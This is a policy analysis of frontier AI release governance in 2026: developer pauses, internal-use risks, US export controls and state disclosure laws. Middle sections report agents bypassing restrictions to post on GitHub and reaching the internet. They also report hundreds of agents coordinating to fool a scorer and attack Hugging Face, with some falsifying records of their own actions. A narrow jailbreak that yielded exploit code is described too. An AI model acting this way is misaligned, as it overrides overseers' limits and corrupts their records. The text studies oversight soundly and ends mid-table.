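Anthropic's original policy had the clearest rule of this kind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

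Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the old structure. First, thresholds, such as those for biology, had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, policymakers in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards future models would need. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

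The security problem, though real, is a weak argument against a promise to pause, because such a promise matters most when adequate safeguards are unavailable. Anthropic's stronger argument is that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. That argument depends on a less careful rival being close behind. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that this situation had "not yet arisen", though it thought it likely enough to prepare for.

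So Anthropic changed the rule before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. The level of safeguards it had already reached had proved manageable. The company announced and explained the change, which was better than quietly breaking the policy, and it had always reserved the right to make revisions. But the change still supports the objection, because nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on the promise to pause.

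The change came as it was getting harder to rule out that models had crossed one threshold. On 10 February Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Under the current version, one way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, models that normally improve ninefold in a year would make two years of progress in one, improving 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic would still have to judge whether AI plausibly caused the acceleration, or whether more staff and chips did. In July it added that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

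Smaller revisions have both tightened and loosened developers' commitments. In 2024 Anthropic extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval favoured frequency over quality. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed that standard's security requirement to exclude all sophisticated insiders. In April 2026 it gave its trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its 2025 revision (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). It began another rewrite in August 2026, after Astra had neared the Critical level. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a published record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise. Anthropic publishes such a record, which makes its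 revisions easier to criticise.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, although it had removed the commitment nine months earlier. It also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented these as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay, and he could extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, which means making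 models behave as their developers intend.

The pause is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that a company in a race will never hold back a product. Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but rivals did copy the first safety framework. Investors did not seem to mind the pause either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

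However, the pause came at a fairly easy time for Anthropic. Its existing models stayed on sale, and it had raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation 11 days earlier, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company was also under growing criticism from AI safety advocates. In June it had argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to companies that kept going. A short pause by a company with a leading model avoids much of that problem, but a long one would not. Since Anthropic set the conditions itself, it can decide that its filters are good enough, or that a rival's new model has made waiting pointless.

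## Models in use inside the company before release

When a developer delays a release, its staff can still write code with the model, run experiments on it and use it to help build the next one. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Two months later, access to the model was still limited even within the company, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A release gate has no effect while a model is used only inside the company. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that a licence to deploy might come too late.

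### Theft, harm and faster research

A thief who copies the weights can use a model whether or not its developer releases it. Holding the model back keeps its outputs from the public, which delays distillation, but only good security protects the weights. A long delay may make theft more attractive, since a rival cannot get the same abilities by paying for access.

A model can also do damage while its developer is training, testing or using it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. They may therefore behave worse than the released version. A release gate does not reduce this risk, and the tests it requires can add to it.

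A model can speed up AI research before anyone outside the company has used it. A release gate stops other companies from using the model in their research but leaves its developer free to do so. A long delay in release could therefore widen the gap between what the developer has and what the public and regulators have seen.

OpenAI's internal model was designed to work unattended for very long periods. In one experiment, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have stopped it, whereas earlier models had given up at that point.

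OpenAI's existing tests had not detected this kind of behaviour. The company paused staff access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

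The case supports the objection to relying on a release gate. But it is also an argument against banning internal use until a model has passed its tests, because limited, closely monitored use by staff exposed a fault that the tests had missed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in early July 2026, when OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that the company described as highly persistent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task. Within days, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models.

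Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents should have been isolated from one another. Some had impossible tasks because of faults in the benchmark. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for each other, and on the evening of 8 July one of them set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

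The agents organised joint projects to fool the automated scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these on 11 July. By that afternoon about 700 agents were taking part. They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than steal the answers. They believed the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

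Less than three days passed between the first message and the attack. The agents were taking the kind of test that release decisions depend on, though nobody was making a release decision at the time. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have needed better controls before the test began, or monitoring fast enough to stop the agents within hours. The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs had ended, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once.

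The investigators' figures are approximate. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents being studied had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

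Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that by September developers could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level. After the attack, the company went further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while staff strengthened its research systems and monitoring. It disclosed the pause in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave well.

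A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training reached the live internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used a public chatbot. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had written a safety case for this work (a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable). It rested on the assumptions that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the incident exposed a gap in its controls.

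OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found freely available information at the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being instructed to. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

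The pause ended on 1 October. By then, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. The September incident shows why even an imperfect safety case is useful. OpenAI had written down its assumptions, so when one failed, it was clear that the argument for continuing had failed too.

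In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move to the next stage. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds begin only after someone has noticed the problem and given the order. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI was aiming in August for an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light.

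These gates apply early enough to catch problems that a release gate misses. But OpenAI runs the reviews itself, and it introduced most of these measures only after something had gone wrong.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive had reached a similar view of timing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The November sequel proposes five principles for legislation:

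1. A developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A developer waits before using a much stronger model to improve its future models.
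5. The government slows progress at the frontier, for example by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic's June plan covered riskier internal models mainly through its six-monthly reports. The first of the new principles would require an assessment before a model does any work.

The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without people taking part or understanding how it does so. Developers have used models for more limited tasks for years, such as writing code to filter training data, so a ban on all use of AI in AI research would go too far. Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

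For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, and it has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of employees, as Johnson reported. Separately, it is delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks.

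### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how far such measures would slow AI progress. It simulates the course of AI development with and without a measure, compares when certain milestones arrive, and reports the median of a wide range of results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these figures:

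| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The pretraining delay has little effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Staff can keep looking for better methods and testing them in small experiments, so the large run starts later but benefits from what they have learned. Most of the 42 days are therefore not lost. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

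A waiting period has a larger effect because it keeps the strongest model out of the research itself, and it does so again with each new model. But the figures for the longer wait are based on applying it to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which might let a developer avoid waiting by improving its models in small steps.

The 14-day wait looks short to people who expect the danger to be extreme. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. The essay assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a far more powerful AI, so six waits would add 84 days. Lifland's group, which wants AI research paused as soon as possible, views the wait more favourably, calling its effect "non-negligible"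 and the wait itself useful practice.

These estimates do not include what a company does with the time. Six weeks of security work could make theft much harder even if the next model arrives only three days later. The 2–3 day figure is strong evidence that Anthropic's training delay will barely slow AI progress, but little evidence of whether the delay will reduce the risk of theft or of harm during internal use.

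### Safety research and verification

Early gates can stop safety research along with other work. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluations as well as training, so it interrupted tests that might have revealed more about the models' behaviour. After the August pause, many jobs had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which shortened the delay to that work, but the pause had still held some of it up.

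Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids this by restricting only capabilities research, but that is hard to tell apart from safety research. When OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions better, the model also stayed within its limits for longer. That work made the model both more capable and safer, and a company eager to continue its research could describe much of it the same way.

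Outsiders can see when a company starts selling a model, but not how its staff use it in the days after training ends. A legal duty to report internal risks would help, though a 14-day wait could begin and end between two reports. Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power a company may use for AI research. Amodei is open to that but prefers blocking unsafe models, because blocking gives companies a reason to make their models safer. An inspector might well find it easier to measure computing power than to judge the purpose of an experiment.

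Embedded evaluators could check that a company observes a waiting period if they had enough access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's list of what investigators need includes running the models themselves, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI decided which events were in scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* found the terms far too restrictive and suggested legally requiring companies to accept outside investigators after serious incidents.

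Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness but admit to a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with developers, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their findings but say this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

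## Government power over release

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release a model. That month President Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models, the Commerce Department's use of export law took two Anthropic models out of service, and officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few customers.

### Four forms of control

A government can have at least four kinds of role in a release, though people often call any of them "licensing". The roles differ most in what happens to the model if the government does nothing.

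| Form | What the developer must do | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Nothing, though it may let the government test the model | The release goes ahead |
| Notification | Tell the government about the model | The release goes ahead |
| Licensing before release | Get permission | The model stays back |
| Recall after release | Withdraw the model when ordered to | The model stays available |

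Biden's 2023 order was a notification rule, while drug and aircraft approval are forms of licensing. Under licensing, a slow or understaffed agency delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. A recall doesn't delay harmless models, but the agency has to notice the danger first, and by then people may have misused the model or built businesses on it. A recall also works only while the developer controls every copy. For open-weight models, licensing is the only one of the four that lets a government reliably stop a dangerous release.

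### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order does not mention biological weapons.

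Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days of government access, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

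The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because the disclaimer covers only that section, and other provisions preserve the agencies' existing legal powers and deny anyone a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under export law ten days later without contradicting the order.

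The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also points out that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official confirmed that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

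That remark appears in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed on 1 September to obtain the records. The group wanted the framework's text, terms, participants and legal basis, but not the classified benchmark. The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged the framework only "very partly" revealed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group.

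In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects UK AISI because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to let American authorities test new models first.

The framework may also leave out open-weight models. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as covering models whose developers do not publish their code, although the group has not seen the full text. If that is right, the framework does not cover models that cannot be withdrawn once released. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of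 the preview.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker who knew them would learn which abilities worry the NSA. It is much harder to see why deadlines, procedures and the criteria for choosing trusted partners should be secret.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. Amazon researchers then found a narrower jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

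The two sides disagree about what followed, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

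At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, or face criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but not why the company needed one, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Protect Democracy's complaint says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

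The letter required a licence only for foreigners to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's own foreign staff also needed a licence, which could have kept some of the researchers best able to fix the safeguards from using the model.

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick could still change the list of partners or bring back the licensing requirement,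 according to The State of AI, a news site. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer filters, therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials worried more about who would use the models than about what the models could do.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Their draft scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps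 with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

On the first of these measures, the Amazon technique would score low. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. If that result is right, shutting down Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has published no evidence against it. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

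### Whether using a model is an export

Export law mostly deals with goods, software and technical information that cross a border. It also covers "deemed exports", in which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Anthropic's users never received the models' weights, so the letter applies to them only if sending a request to a model and reading the answer counts as an export.

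Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a company that particular exports need a licence because they might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. It has regularly sent such "is informed" letters about chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds that the method is familiar but was used here with unprecedented breadth.

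Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal basis plausible but distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its outputs and all access to it. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff rather than ordinary users. Some outputs might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign access is harder to justify, because most requests to a model have nothing to do with weapons. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous requests from the rest.

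Mayer Brown raises further doubts. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it may not already have it. The military-intelligence rule also names particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country.

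The government's theory addresses a real danger. A hostile intelligence service that gets a working cyberattack from a model can do the same damage with or without the weights. But that argument would support controls on dangerous outputs, or on users from particular countries, much better than a rule that covers a Canadian who wants help with a contract.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to vacate.

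Export law also doesn't match the risk. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that open-weight models have so far not faced export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. If remote use counts as an export, the law will be strictest on hosted models, which the developer can monitor and switch off.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

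OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 partly returned. At the government's request, OpenAI offered the model first to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

It is unclear how much say the government had over individual customers. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. If officials could reject names, they were in effect licensing the model customer by customer rather than just being notified. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government, but no published document gives its terms.

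OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order, so it could have refused. But it had good reason to comply, because it had just seen the government force its main competitor to withdraw two models.

### How the actions measure up

Five tests help in judging these uses of government power: whether companies know the standard in advance, whether the government gives its reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether anyone can appeal, and whether it acts fast enough.

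The government did worst at setting a known standard. Developers outside the favoured group cannot read the framework, and nobody has published the rule under which Fable 5 failed. The letter did not specify how resistant to jailbreaks the model had to be. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a frontier model, because no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak. That seems right, so a scale of jailbreak severity would be useful to the government as well as to companies.

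Officials gave reasons for the decision only afterward, and the reasons varied. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Semafor had reported another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. A company needs to know which concern prompted an order, because it can fix a jailbreak with a better filter but would have to drop some of its partners to fix a problem with them.

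The evidence on equal treatment is mixed. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. This supports the suspicion that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion, but it was private and came before OpenAI's launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal order after it had launched. Customers also had no published criteria to explain why one company was a trusted partner and its competitor was not.

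Anthropic had no real way to appeal. It could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, so Legion has to argue that the department exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead, and HSF Kramer, another law firm, suggests that cooperation may get faster results than litigation. It probably did here, but few companies can hold daily talks with the government. In a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the lawsuit, Legion complained that it lost the models without notice, disclosed criteria or any process for getting them back.

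The government did best on speed. Kessler explained that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the outcome by saying that officials had worked through their concerns with Anthropic in just two weeks. If attackers were already using a model to break into hospitals, an order that took effect in 90 minutes could save lives.

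But no other department had to check the evidence, so a mistake could take effect just as quickly. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, observed that the order also came before the classified testing process could have been in place. An emergency power would be easier to defend if each order lapsed after a few days unless the agency published its reasons and a court could review them. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic had proposed similar limits on a power to stop releases.

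### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

A White House spokeswoman, quoted by IAPP, called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. Kessler expected the government to write more rules for frontier releases, but told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily improve national security. Voluntary review lets the government start without waiting for Congress and change the tests as models improve.

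Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that the bureau could restrict the models of any company that ignored the order's process, and that developers now knew this, according to S&P Global (2026). Critics describe the system in similar terms. HSF Kramer says the threat of sudden export controls makes refusing to take part very risky, and Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

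"De facto licensing" describes the pressure on companies well, but it overstates the government's legal power. No law makes a developer wait for permission, and both companies have released new frontier models since August. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved those releases, changed them or did not intervene. A licensing law could require the agency to decide by a deadline and publish its reasons, whereas the current arrangement can put similar pressure on a company without either requirement.

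Members of both parties complained. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making policy through private letters rather than open rules that apply to everyone. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

Critics of a legal power to block releases can cite June as a warning of how an administration might use it. Supporters can reply that the government blocked two models without any such law, and with none of the limits a law could impose. The supporters have the stronger argument, because refusing to pass a law would leave the export power in place. But their argument holds only if the new law replaces that power for AI models. Otherwise an administration that disliked the new limits could avoid them by sending another letter under the export power.

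### China's rules on release and export

China already controls releases at home, although critics of release controls often object that they would slow only American companies. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a provider that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The filing is formally a notification, but in practice the regulator can keep a service off the market until it accepts the filing. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after getting approval.

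China also publishes more of its standard than the United States does. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These tests mainly cover what a chatbot says, including about politics, rather than whether an AI agent could take over a computer network. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

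On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, treated such use as an export. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

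Chinese companies also face release controls, but China's filing rules do little to delay models with the abilities that worried US officials in June. A Chinese developer could train a model that is good at cyberattacks, use it internally and perhaps publish its weights, without having to pass a public test of those abilities. If the United States held back similar models for long, its companies would lose sales and its cyber defenders would lose useful tools, while attackers might soon have a Chinese alternative.

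The June recall was too short to affect technical progress much, but it may have damaged trust in American suppliers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that some allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when they lost access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight". Foreign hospitals and banks that share this worry can download a Chinese open-weight model, which no government can switch off. They would have less reason to do so if the American review had published rules and reliable deadlines.

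## Disclosure duties and outside audits

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to publish their safety rules, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. These laws give no official the power to stop a release. The European Union imposes similar duties, but its regulator can also require a developer to withdraw a model.

### How disclosure works without a power to block

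California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and became the template for the other two. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

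Outsiders can hold a company to its promises and check its claims only if it publishes them. SB 53 therefore requires publication and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Other information goes only to the state. Developers report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. These documents are exempt from public-records requests because they could help attackers. Employees who work on such risks can report concerns to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for doing so. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

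The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a person closely directs the model, although such misuse was a large part of the concern about Mythos Preview.

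Supporters see disclosure as a way to learn before writing stricter rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Voluntary disclosure had been declining when SB 53 took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions and several new companies. The index measures openness rather than safety. Companies revealed least about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release, and SB 53 does not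 require them to publish any of these.

### The four sets of rules

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
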